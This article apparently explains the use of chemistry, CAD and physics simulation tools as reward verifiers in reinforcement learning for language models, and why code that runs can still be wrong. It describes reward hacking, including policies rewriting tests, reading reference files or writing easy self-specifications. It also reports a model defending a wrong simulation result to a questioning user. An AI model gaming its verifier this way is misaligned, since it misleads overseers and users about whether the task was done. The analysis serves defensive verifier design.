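# Deterministic scientific tools as verifiers in reinforcement learning, and the limits of executability as a proxy for correctness

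## How a tool's output becomes a reward, and what a successful run proves

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a computer program, rather than a human judge, scores each output. The program can simply compare a number with an answer key, but increasingly it is a scientific tool such as a chemistry toolkit, physics solver, optimisation solver, simulator or proof checker. These tools suit the job because they take little compute and are mostly deterministic, meaning that they return the same result for the same input. They enforce only the constraints their developers built in, so a structural solver will compute the stresses in a bridge even if the bridge is too short to reach the far bank.

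Executability, the most basic property a tool can check, means that an output parses and runs without an error. Checking it requires no answer key or expert, so it is the easiest reward to set up in any field that has software, but it is a weak proxy for correctness.

### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request for a program that builds a bracket, and the policy samples several outputs. The training system runs a *verifier*, a program that checks each output, and converts its verdict into a numerical reward. An update then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs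 less probable. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that an error in the reward can spread into later rounds, because each update changes the outputs that training collects next.

The model's update uses only the number the tool returns. A solver may work through a thousand equations to compute that number, but none of the intermediate steps reach the model.

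*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, gave RLVR its name. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores outputs with a reward model, typically a second neural network that learns to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of that method and put a deterministic function in the reward model's place. Training maximises the expected value of

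v(x, y) − β · KL[π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the output and v the verifier's score. The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from a frozen starting copy π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

Many systems that train on tool verdicts use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each output with the others that the policy sampled for the same prompt. In the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, output i in a group of G outputs has the advantage

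A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where R_i is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it does not. A positive advantage makes the output more probable, a negative one less. Every token in the output gets the same value, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A program with forty good lines and one bad call therefore takes the same penalty on all forty-one.

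### Four programs and an execution reward

Suppose the task is to write a program that builds a bracket with two bolt holes, and the reward is 1 for any program that runs. The policy samples four programs. One builds a plain cube, another builds the right bracket, and the other two are serious attempts that crash, perhaps because each calls a function that the library does not have.

| Program | Runs | Reward | Advantage |
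|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cube | yes | 1 | +1 |
| Correct bracket | yes | 1 | +1 |
| Serious attempt | no | 0 | −1 |
| Serious attempt | no | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the cube and the bracket equally, and it makes both serious attempts less likely, including whatever they got right.

A cube takes one line of code and almost always runs, while an ambitious program has more places to fail. If ambitious programs run 60% of the time, their average reward is 0.6, against about 1 for the cube. Each update therefore makes the policy more likely to produce cubes, and the effect compounds over many rounds. This pressure disappears only when every output in a group runs. All rewards then equal the mean, so all advantages are zero and training no longer favors any output over another, even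 though half of them may be cubes.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare passes a larger advantage, which matters when the verifier is weak. If a fraction p of the group passes, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so each passing output has the advantage √((1−p)/p). In a group of eight, a single passing output has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whereas each of seven passing outputs has about 0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards questions on which the outputs vary little in correctness. It also reports a proposal to drop the division, though this weakens the signal from hard questions that the model rarely gets right. The formula treats every pass the same, whether or not the output is correct, so a wrong output that is the only one to pass on a hard prompt gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

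### The ladder of checks

A check can establish several things about an output, including that it runs. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The text is well-formed code or input | A call to a function that does not exist |
| It runs | The tool finished without an error | A cube in place of a bracket |
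| It converges | The solver's iterations settled within a tolerance | An accurate solution for the wrong load |
| It satisfies invariants | Relations that hold in any correct result, such as conservation of mass, hold here | A system in which nothing happens |
| It matches a reference | The result agrees with an expert solution or known value on some measured quantity | A gear with the wrong number of teeth |
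| It is what was asked | The output meets the *specification*, the statement of what is wanted | A faithful answer to a badly put request |

A program can compute every check in the table except the last, which it can approximate only to the extent that someone has written the request in a testable form. In practice, some checks don't apply or can be done out of order. Building a simple solid involves no iteration that has to converge, and a designer can compare a program's text with a reference program before running either.

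### Text-to-CAD: execution as a gate

Computer-aided design (CAD) is a good first example because a wrong answer is easy to picture. The model receives a description or an image of a mechanical part and writes a short program, usually in CadQuery, a Python library for building solids. A geometry engine runs the program and either produces a solid or fails.

Models once struggled to write CAD programs that run, but this is much less of a problem now. In *CAD-Coder*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's programs failed to run 93% of the time on their test set, and that those of their own small, open base model failed 99% of the time before any training. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, used another test set and measured a failure rate of 2% for the general model GPT-5.6-Sol and for two specialised CAD systems. A reward for execution could not have distinguished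 between these three, although they differ a good deal in how closely their solids match the reference. On the usual measure, intersection over union (the volume that two solids share divided by the volume that they cover together), they scored 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72.

A similar gap appears within a single training pipeline. In *From Intent to Execution*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on worked examples alone. About 91% of its programs ran, but their average overlap with the reference was only about 50%. At this stage, the model had learned to write code that runs but not yet to get the dimensions right.

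Zhai and colleagues warn that rewarding execution alone drives the policy towards trivial shapes, "degenerating into a simple cube". They give this as a reason for their design, but none of the runs in their ablation (a set of trials that each leave out part of the reward) used execution alone. The arithmetic of the four programs supports their warning, but they did not measure how quickly a given model would collapse into cubes.

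The common remedy keeps execution as a condition and pays for something else. Niu and colleagues use a product:

R = R_exec · (λ_geom · R_geom + λ_eval · R_eval)

R_exec is 1 if the program runs and 0 otherwise, R_geom is the overlap with the reference solid, and R_eval is a score from GPT-4o for how well the code fits the design intent (so this verifier is not wholly deterministic). A crash wipes out everything. Zhai and colleagues use a sum instead:

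R = 0.1 · R_exec + 0.3 · R_con + 1.0 · R_iou

Here R_exec also requires the program to produce a solid of positive volume, and R_iou is the overlap. R_con is the share of the reference program's design relations, such as mirrored features or proportions, that a pattern matcher finds in the text of the new program. Because the matcher doesn't run the code, a program that crashes can still receive a reward of up to 0.3.

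The four bracket programs show the difference. Suppose the cube overlaps the bracket by 0.3 and contains 10% of the relations, while each crashed attempt contains 80%. Leaving the GPT-4o score out of the product gives the following advantages.

| Program | Execution only | Execution × overlap | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cube | +1 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| Correct bracket | +1 | +1.65 | +1.71 |
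| Each serious attempt | −1 | −0.80 | −0.70 |

Both designs stop reinforcing the cube. But neither ranks a genuine attempt that crashes above it, so until correct programs become common in the samples, training still somewhat favors simple shapes that are unlikely to crash.

The measured effects depend heavily on the set-up. Zhai and colleagues started every variant from the same supervised model and sampled groups of four:

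| Reward | Programs that fail (%) | Overlap | Geometric relations satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 1 | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Execution and overlap | 1 | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Execution and code relations | 1 | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| All three | 0 | 0.734 | 0.913 |

Rewarding execution plus overlap left the model slightly worse than before, and the reported explanation is sparse feedback. The differences are small and come without error bars. A larger experiment shows that overlap can be an effective reward. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct a part from its mesh, one operation at a time. The reward equals the overlap, or zero if the code fails. Training samples 32 candidates per step and keeps only groups in which at least one candidate improves the solid. On a set of real mechanical parts, overlap rose from 75.2% to 88.2%, and the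 share of programs that produced no valid solid fell from 12.0% to 0.7%.

Guan and colleagues reward closeness of surfaces instead of shared volume. They sample points on both solids and compute the Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. Code that fails or produces a distance above 0.5 gets no reward. Below 0.5, the reward rises linearly from 0.01 to 1 as the distance shrinks. Training on this reward, plus a small one for format, cut the mean distance (in thousandths) from 74.55 to 17.34, but the share of failing programs fell only from 5.33% to 4.95%. Adding worked examples of step-by-step planning before reinforcement learning brought the figures to 6.54 and 1.45%. When they removed the format reward, the model began to write invalid code after about 200 steps, which left the distance calculation with no solids to compare,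 and the run halted. So rewarding geometry without support for execution also failed, though partly because the scoring code could not handle the missing solids.

A high overlap does not prove that the program is correct. Kabisov and colleagues observe that a polygonal prism can replace a cylinder, and that a program that packs a shape with tiny blocks would score well but be useless to an engineer. Their own model gets the body of a gear right but the number of teeth wrong, because one tooth more or less hardly changes the geometry that remains to be matched. All the failed reconstructions they show build without error into closed solids.

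### Repeatable is not right

It is easy to slide from "the tool gives the same answer every time" to "the tool gives the right answer". A mass on a frictionless spring shows how far apart the two can be. With position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω, the motion obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x. The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to compute it, advances in steps of length dt and uses the values from the start of each step:

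x_new = x + v·dt
v_new = v − ω²x·dt

The energy per unit mass is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression produces two cross terms, −ω²xv·dt and +ω²xv·dt, which cancel. What remains is

E_new = (1 + ω²dt²) · E

A frictionless spring conserves energy, but the simulated one gains a small fraction of its energy at every step, whatever its position and speed. With ω·dt = 0.01, that fraction is one part in ten thousand. After 10,000 steps, about sixteen swings, the energy has grown by a factor of 1.0001^10,000, or roughly 2.7.

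No step raises an error, and a second run reproduces the same growth to the last digit, so repeating or averaging runs cannot expose the mistake. A time step ten times smaller reduces the growth over the same period to about 10%. Updating the velocity first, then using the new velocity to move the mass, removes the steady drift. A check that energy stays constant would catch the mistake in the original program, but it would also pass a simulation in which the mass stays at rest, or an accurate simulation of a spring with the wrong stiffness.

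Engineers distinguish *verification*, which establishes that a computation solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, which establishes that they are the right equations. The Euler drift is a failure of verification. If the real spring has friction, a flawless solver for the frictionless equations passes verification but fails validation, because the real mass slows down and stops. Language models that write simulation inputs can fail in the same way, when the simulation runs without errors but models the wrong physics. The machine learning term "verifier" can be confusing here, because an RLVR verifier often does less than verification in the engineers' sense, and it does validation only if someone has supplied measurements or an expert's solution to compare with.

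### Verifier errors and reward hacking

A verifier can accept a wrong output (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Both errors feed directly into the advantages, so training reinforces false positives and suppresses false negatives. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how much harm each does.

Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the specification, as two ways of scoring CAD reconstructions show. Before measuring overlap, Zhai and colleagues centre both solids, rescale them to a common size and try several rotations, because a single image does not determine a part's scale. Kabisov and colleagues do none of this when they evaluate a reconstruction. They hold that a program that builds the right shape at the wrong size or in the wrong place has not reconstructed the part. A correctly shaped bracket at double size gets full marks for overlap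 under Zhai's method and poor marks under Kabisov's. The full marks are a false positive for a machinist, who needs the right size, while the poor marks are a false negative for someone who wanted only the shape.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Kabisov and colleagues found a clear case with their own metric. Because overlap ignores the kind of surface, they devised a surface score that matches points by both position and the direction the surface faces. When they used it as a reward, the surface score rose from 0.686 to 0.729 on a sample of 1,000 mechanical parts, but overlap fell from 0.803 to 0.759 and the median Chamfer distance doubled. Training the same starting model on overlap instead raised overlap to 0.875 and the surface score to 0.703. They kept the surface score for evaluation only, where it had been a useful measure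 of models that did not train on it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy reward and the true reward are *hackable* if one policy earns a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and increasing the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

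An execution reward fails this test. If the user wants a bracket, a policy that always builds a cube receives an average execution reward of 1 but an average true reward of 0. A policy that always makes a serious attempt at the bracket, succeeding half the time and crashing the other half, averages 0.5 on both.

Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both put all policies in the same order. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, since a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because no plan can then score higher than another on the proxy and lower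 on the true reward. It becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while one that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. This happens because average reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation, and two non-constant linear functions must rank all policies the same way if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The random case is the relevant one for language models because they sample their outputs.

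The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It covers finite environments, and Skalse and colleagues call its definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts a policy that does very well on the true reward and badly on the proxy, which training would rarely find. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, and calling a proxy hackable means only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, protection has to come from restricting the policies or limiting the optimisation. The KL term in the RLVR objective limits optimisation, although Kabisov and colleagues trained without it and found no consistent difference on their full test sets.

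### Three ways a verifier fails

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three conditions that a program must meet to serve as a verifier, which is useful because each failure needs a different fix.

The run itself has to be reliable. Even with a deterministic tool, a correct program can fail because of a missing library, a full disk or a time limit on an overloaded machine. Zhang and colleagues recommend distinguishing outputs that fail the check from those for which the check did not run properly. Some training systems discard the second kind. Small random errors can also matter. Zhai and colleagues estimate overlap during training from 8,192 random points, which leaves an uncertainty of at least half a percentage point at an overlap of 0.7. This is negligible when outputs differ. But if all four programs in a group build the same solid and the code draws new points for each, their rewards differ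 only by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise into advantages of ordinary size.

The acceptance condition has to capture the task. The cube and the gear with the wrong number of teeth both pass because the condition is too weak. Guan and colleagues suspect it is also too weak for very thin parts and internal cavities, where sparsely sampled points may miss a defect and encourage reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues cite work on logic puzzles in which a verifier tested only the visible examples, so it rewarded models for listing those examples instead of finding the rule. Retesting the output on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle exposed the shortcut. Neither more reliable hardware nor repeating the same check fixes this kind of failure.

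Finally, the policy must not be able to alter the check. An agent that can edit files may rewrite the tests or replace the code that scores it, and researchers have built environments with writable tests to study this behavior. CAD tasks carry a similar risk because a CadQuery script is an ordinary Python program. If the reference solid is stored on the machine that runs the script, the script could open that file and return its contents, scoring a perfect overlap. Running each script in an isolated process, with no access to the reference files or the network, prevents this.

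## Simulation inputs that run but solve the wrong equations

A wrong physics simulation is harder to spot than a cube in place of a bracket, because its output is usually a smooth, plausible map of temperature, pressure or concentration. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) measures how often language models produce such simulations. It introduces MooseBench, a set of 220 written requests for the open-source simulation platform MOOSE, and compares the models' input files with expert versions. When three models each had one attempt per request, 41% to 60% of the input files that ran described a different physical problem from the one requested.

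Song and colleagues studied how such files are accepted and repaired. They did not train any model by reinforcement learning, so applying their results to rewards requires an inference, though a fairly direct one.

### From an equation to an input file

Laws such as heat conduction are expressed as partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity varies in space to how it changes in time. These equations rarely have an exact formula as a solution on realistic shapes, so engineers approximate the solution with the finite element method, which divides the object into a mesh of small cells. According to MOOSE's *Finite Element Concepts*, the method then writes the solution as a sum of simple "shape functions", each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. This usually produces a large system of algebraic equations for the coefficients, which a computer can readily solve, according to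 MOOSE's *What is the Finite Element Method?*.

A sum of simple functions cannot satisfy the original equation at every point, so the method works with a less strict version called the *weak form*. Song and colleagues illustrate it with water seeping steadily through porous rock. Without gravity, the pressure p obeys

−∇ · ((K/μ) ∇p) = 0

where K is the permeability of the rock and μ the viscosity of the water. Multiplying by a test function ψ, integrating over the rock and then integrating by parts gives

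∫ ∇ψ · (K/μ)∇p dΩ − ∫ ψ (K/μ)∇p · n dΓ = 0

The first integral is over the volume and the second is over the boundary, where n points outwards. The left-hand side is the *residual*. The solver searches for a pressure field that makes the residual zero for every test function it uses.

A MOOSE input file lists the residual term by term. MOOSE's *Kernels System* defines a kernel as "a piece of physics", meaning an object that adds one or more terms to the volume part of the residual. Other objects add boundary terms or fix values on the boundary, and material objects supply coefficients. For the seepage problem, the file specifies the physics with one kernel for Darcy flow, boundary pressures of a million pascals on the left and zero on the right, and a material that sets K/μ to 10⁻⁹.

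The file correctly has no boundary objects for the top and bottom of the rock. Without one, the boundary integral vanishes, which is mathematically the same as sealing that side. So if a model omits an inlet, the simulation treats that side as sealed and gives no error message. Coefficients can also be omitted without an error. MOOSE's basic diffusion kernel multiplies two gradients and has no coefficient, so using it when the request specifies a diffusivity in effect sets the diffusivity to 1.

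### What convergence certifies

The solver starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients until the residual defined in the file is close enough to zero. It can converge even when the file contains the wrong equations, because the calculation doesn't use the request.

One of the MooseBench requests shows how much room this leaves. A substance with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s spreads through a square with sides of one metre. The left side stays at zero concentration, one mole per square metre enters through the right side each second, and the other two sides are insulated. The square starts empty and the simulation covers two seconds. The problem is simple enough to solve exactly, and so are three faulty versions of it:

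| Input | Concentration at the right side (mol/m³) |
|---|---|
| As requested | 5.0 after 2 seconds |
| Diffusivity of 1 instead of 0.1 | 1.0 after 2 seconds |
| No time derivative, so a steady problem | 10.0 |
| No inflow condition | 0 at all times |

A finite element solver would converge on all four. The last is the easiest, since the initial guess of zero is already the solution.

Song and colleagues give an example in which a substance diffuses through a rectangle with a round hole in it, at a rate that varies from place to place. A source supplies the substance, and none passes through the wall of the hole. They made five inputs with one change each: a hole that absorbs the substance, a missing source, a uniform diffusivity, a steady-state problem in place of a time-dependent one, and a wrong starting distribution. All five ran to completion and produced plausible fields, so a check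 that only tests whether the file runs would accept them all.

A simulation can converge and conserve mass while solving a different problem from the one requested. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around JutulDarcy, a simulator of underground flow. The paper treats a completed run as a certificate of physical validity, because JutulDarcy finishes only if the solver converges and the errors in mass conservation fall below set tolerances. These conditions rule out more than crashes, but they apply to whatever problem the input file describes. In *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026), simulations of carbon dioxide storage passed a mass balance while injecting 5 or 10 kg per second instead of the requested 2 kg. Lie and colleagues accept that a successful run does not settle whether the simulation matches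 the user's intent. They also found that the simulator's defaults can fill gaps in a request without appearing in the agent's log of assumptions.

### Reading the equation back from the file

A MOOSE file lists the terms of its equation, so a program can identify the equation by reading the file. Song and colleagues' verifier does this without using a solver or a language model.

The verifier first looks up each kernel in a table of known types, which gives the kind of term (diffusion, reaction, time derivative and so on) and where its coefficient is stored. It records each term with its variable, coefficient, coupled variables, region and material properties, then adds the boundary conditions, starting values, domain, time span and whether the problem is steady. Song and colleagues call the resulting list a *physics contract*. If an object is missing from the table, or the verifier cannot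 recover a value, the contract lists that item as unknown and gives the reason.

The verifier then normalises the contract, because two files can express the same problem differently. The residual is a sum, so two diffusion kernels with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06 are equivalent to one with 0.1, and the verifier adds them. It drops conditions that state a default, such as an insulated side in a simple diffusion problem or a starting value of zero. In a steady problem, it also ignores the starting values of the unknowns, which serve only as the solver's first guess.

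The verifier then pairs the items with those in a reference contract and compares them one by one. If variables have different names, it matches them by the terms that act on them. Numbers must agree to one part in a million. Each comparison ends as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A missing term counts as violated, or as unresolved if an unknown object could be supplying it. The whole input counts as satisfied only if every check is satisfied and no unknown items remain.

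The faulty input for the square with the wrong diffusivity fails on a coefficient ("expected 0.1, found 1"). The steady one fails because it lacks a time derivative and has the wrong time regime, and the last one fails because it lacks a boundary condition. Song and colleagues also compute an *intent fidelity score*, the weighted share of checks that an input satisfies. The weight is 4 for a missing time derivative and 0.7 for a wrong number.

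Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the 220 expert files in ways whose effect they knew. It accepted all 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term in two. A plain comparison of objects and parameters would have flagged 742 of these. Of 1,313 harmful changes, such as doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction, the verifier flagged 1,286. It accepted none of the other 27, of which nine were unresolved and 18 left no equation to reconstruct. They also solved a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless rewrites left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 harmful changes that allowed a comparison altered it.

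These numbers come from expert files, and the table covers 762 of the 766 kernel terms in those files. Model-written files are messier. The comparison is also literal, so a correct input in different units fails. The verifier can be no more accurate than its reference. In MOOSE, a positive reaction coefficient removes a substance, and a revision of the benchmark found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign in 34 of the expert files. Before the revision, the verifier would have marked the correct sign for those terms as a violation.

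The verifier does not check the coordinate system, mesh fineness, solver convergence or discretisation error (the error from replacing a continuous field with a finite number of cells). In engineering terms, it does part of validation and no verification.

### How often runnable inputs are wrong

The MooseBench requests describe problems in heat conduction, flow through porous rock, elasticity, plasticity and the evolution of material phases, without naming any MOOSE objects. Song and colleagues tested ten settings. In three, the model received only the request. In the other seven, it first wrote its own contract from the request and then wrote the input file, and a program corrected object and parameter names before the run.

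| Model | Every check satisfied | Unresolved only | Violation | All runnable inputs (of 220) | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the request alone* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 27 | 59 | 145 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 13 | 66 | 112 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 6 | 55 | 91 | 60% |
| *After writing a contract* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 18 | 75 | 132 | 57% |
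| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 9 | 52 | 78 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 8 | 73 | 110 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 9 | 97 | 143 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75 | 18 | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 63% |

(The verifier could not reconstruct an equation from any of Qwen3-14B's runnable inputs, or from one of Qwen3-32B's.)

An input counts as "runnable" if MOOSE exits normally, starts solving before the first error, or reports no error within two seconds. Counting only runs that finish is stricter but barely changes the result. For the three models given only the request, 39% to 56% of completed runs still violate the reference.

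GPT-6 Sol produced slightly more runnable inputs than GPT-6.1 Terra (143 against 133), but Terra produced twice as many that satisfy every check. Writing out a contract first lowered GPT-5.4's violation rate only from 59% to 57%. All the GPT models ran with reasoning turned off and made one attempt per request, so the table probably understates what they can do.

Most of the errors are in the physics. Among the 180 runnable inputs with violations in the request-only settings, 104 have a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a missing, extra or wrong term, and 24 a wrong initial condition. Some inputs have more than one of these errors. Only seven have errors solely in the size of the domain or the time span. The prompt told the models to copy every value from the request and never to substitute 1.0, yet 46 of GPT-5.4's 66 faulty inputs had a wrong coefficient. Sonnet 4.6 had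 more trouble with boundary conditions, which were wrong in 33 of its 59 faulty inputs.

A violation need not affect the answer much, so Song and colleagues solved the request-only outputs for 98 of the cases. They measured the error as

‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖

where u holds the solution at a fixed set of points and u_ref the reference solution at the same points. A field that is zero everywhere has an error of 1, and one with the wrong sign an error of 2. Of 63 outputs with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median errors were 1.93 and 0.000037. These figures cover only the runs that allowed a comparison, 120 out of 294 including nine unresolved ones. Most of the rest crashed, used a different domain or time span, or had fields that did not correspond to the reference.

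One exception was an input that matched the reference almost perfectly despite a reported violation. The violation was a false alarm, because the model had rewritten the equation for an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion equation that the verifier did not recognise. Two other inputs satisfied every check but were still off by about 100%. They contained the right equations and had finer meshes than the reference. But the reaction takes place in a layer about 0.3 mm thick, and the cells in all four meshes, the models' and the experts', were 1 to 5 mm wide, so neither the models' solutions nor the expert ones can be trusted in these two cases.

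### The same gap in other settings

Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported an early sign of this gap in *FEABench*. They asked models to operate COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite element package, and compute a target value for each of 15 problems. Their best system was an agent that revised its code in response to COMSOL's messages. 88% of its lines executed, but a program can fail to produce an answer even when most of its lines run. The agent produced a valid-looking target value for only two problems, and only one was within 10% of the correct value. The correct value in that case was 18.3 °C and the agent's was 20 °C, COMSOL's default temperature. Mudur and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had not solved the problem, so even a comparison with a known value can pass by luck if the tolerance is loose.

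The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Much of its difficulty was in operating COMSOL. In a separate test, an agent attempted the same problems in ordinary Python, where writing code that ran was no longer an obstacle. It produced valid-looking values for 11 problems, but only four were within 10% of the correct answer.

Taverniers and colleagues found a similar pattern with GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock mechanics. Documentation and worked examples raised the number of Claude Sonnet 4.6's inputs with a valid structure from 5 of 20 to all 20, but none of those 20 passed the full set of checks because the initial states or well controls were wrong. All 20 passed once ordinary code calculated those quantities and tidied up the files. In an extreme case during development, a model rewrote an input to remove some warnings and deleted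 the event that drove the solver. GEOS accepted the file but exited without taking a single time step.

The researchers in both of these projects knew what to look for. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a user who did not, a researcher with no background in fluid mechanics who used GPT and Claude to build a MOOSE model of a furnace that grows graphene from methane. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants wrote the transport of methane as ∇ · (uY) when it should have been ∇ · (ρuY), where u is the gas velocity, ρ its density and Y the fraction of methane. The two forms differ only by a constant factor if the density is constant, but the gas in the furnace heats from 300 K to 1,273 K and its density falls about fourfold. If nothing reacts, Y should stay uniform, and the correct form allows this because ∇ · (ρu) is zero in steady flow. The wrong form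 leaves a term Y∇ · u, roughly 100 Y per second, which acts as a sink. The simulation converged and showed methane running low near the copper on which graphene grows, where a real reaction would consume it.

In a later version of the simulation model, graphene covered the copper about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this, Claude defended the result with increasingly detailed arguments about reaction rates. Someone found the errors only by checking the terms by hand against published rate expressions, a check that the MooseBench verifier essentially automates. This is a single case study, but it gives some reason to doubt that a language model's own review can replace an independent check.

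### Repair with a right or wrong specification

Song and colleagues tested that question directly. Each model wrote a contract from the request and then an input file. The model had one chance to repair the file after receiving either MOOSE's log, the verifier's report, or an instruction to check the file against the request and contract. The verifier compared the file with the model's own contract. The researchers used the expert reference only to score the outcome.

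Compared with the self-check, the report raised the fidelity scores of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B by 0.024 each. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 by 0.037, GPT-5.4 mini by 0.018 and GPT-6 Luna by 0.048. For the other two models, the differences were too small to tell whether the report helped or hurt.

Accurate feedback can make the code worse when the model's contract is wrong. Suppose a request gives a diffusivity of 0.1, and the model writes 0.1 in the file but 1 in the contract. The verifier correctly reports that the two disagree and lists the file as being in violation, so the model changes the right number to the wrong one. Removing a reported violation in this way introduced a new one against the expert reference in 28 of the 35 cases where the report left GPT-5.4 mini's file worse than before, and in 30 of the 54 such cases for GPT-5.4. The self-check used the same contracts but led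 to this pattern in only 0 and 2 cases, respectively, presumably because a model enforces a mistake less thoroughly when it reviews its own work.

To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the contracts' errors in stages and repeated the repair. The table shows the report's score minus the self-check's score.

| Share of correctable errors fixed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
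| None | −0.037 | −0.018 | −0.048 |
| One third | 0.000 | +0.025 | −0.021 |
| Two thirds | +0.026 | +0.041 | −0.001 |
| All | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.012 |

With the expert's contract, the verifier's report beat the self-check for all four models tested, including GPT-6 Sol. So the verifier improves the code when the contract is good and makes it worse when the contract is bad. The average accuracy of a model's contracts does not predict which will happen. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate contracts of the seven models, but the report still harmed it more than most.

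Running the files would not have revealed the damage. With its own contract, GPT-5.4 produced 143 runnable files after the report and 138 after the self-check, but the files produced after the report matched the request less closely.

### What this implies for a reward

Rewards based on running simulations are already in use. *MDAgent2* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to write scripts for LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program. The training system runs each candidate script, and a reward model scores the code and its results.

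If the reward depended on execution alone and a policy's samples resembled GPT-6 Sol's inputs, about two thirds of the rewarded outputs would solve the wrong problem. Training might also push the policy towards simpler inputs, as with the cubes. A basic diffusion kernel, which fixes the coefficient at 1, needs no material block, so it has fewer ways to fail than a kernel that reads the requested diffusivity from one. Nobody has measured this effect on MooseBench, but models already use a coefficient of 1 by mistake without any such incentive.

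The structural verifier would make a much better reward, provided that every training request came with a reliable reference. However, its fidelity score penalizes wrong numbers only lightly. The square with ten times the requested diffusivity would score above 0.95, even though its answer is off by a factor of five. This hardly matters if the group also contains a correct input, which would score higher, but otherwise the input with the wrong diffusivity could well have the highest score and be reinforced. Rewarding only inputs that satisfy every check avoids this, but gives no signal on requests that the policy never gets entirely right.

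If unresolved checks count as passes, a policy can hide a wrong coefficient in a tabulated function, which the verifier cannot read. If they count as failures, training discourages correct inputs that use objects outside the table. Excluding outputs with unresolved checks from the update avoids both errors, but it would have discarded 27 of Sonnet 4.6's 145 runnable inputs.

Expert references are expensive, but the repair experiment shows that letting a model write its own specification goes wrong even when no reward is at stake. In training, the policy would control both sides of the comparison and could earn full marks by writing an easy specification and a file to match.

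Even with a correct reference, the mesh would go unchecked. Coarse meshes run faster, so if training also imposed a time limit, a policy could earn the full reward more reliably by using cells too large to resolve the solution. The two inputs that passed every check but were off by 100% used such cells.

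## Testing a finished simulation against physical laws and required behaviour

The MooseBench verifier compares an input file with an expert's version, so an expert has to write a file for every request. An alternative is to run the simulation and test its result. Some tests check that the result satisfies physical laws, which apply whatever the user requested. For example, a sealed container must hold as much material at the end as at the start. Other tests check for behaviour the user requested, such as pressure returning to a target range after a change in load. The same physical law can be used to test thousands of simulations, but a simulation of the wrong alloy may also satisfy it.

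### The AutoMOOSE tests

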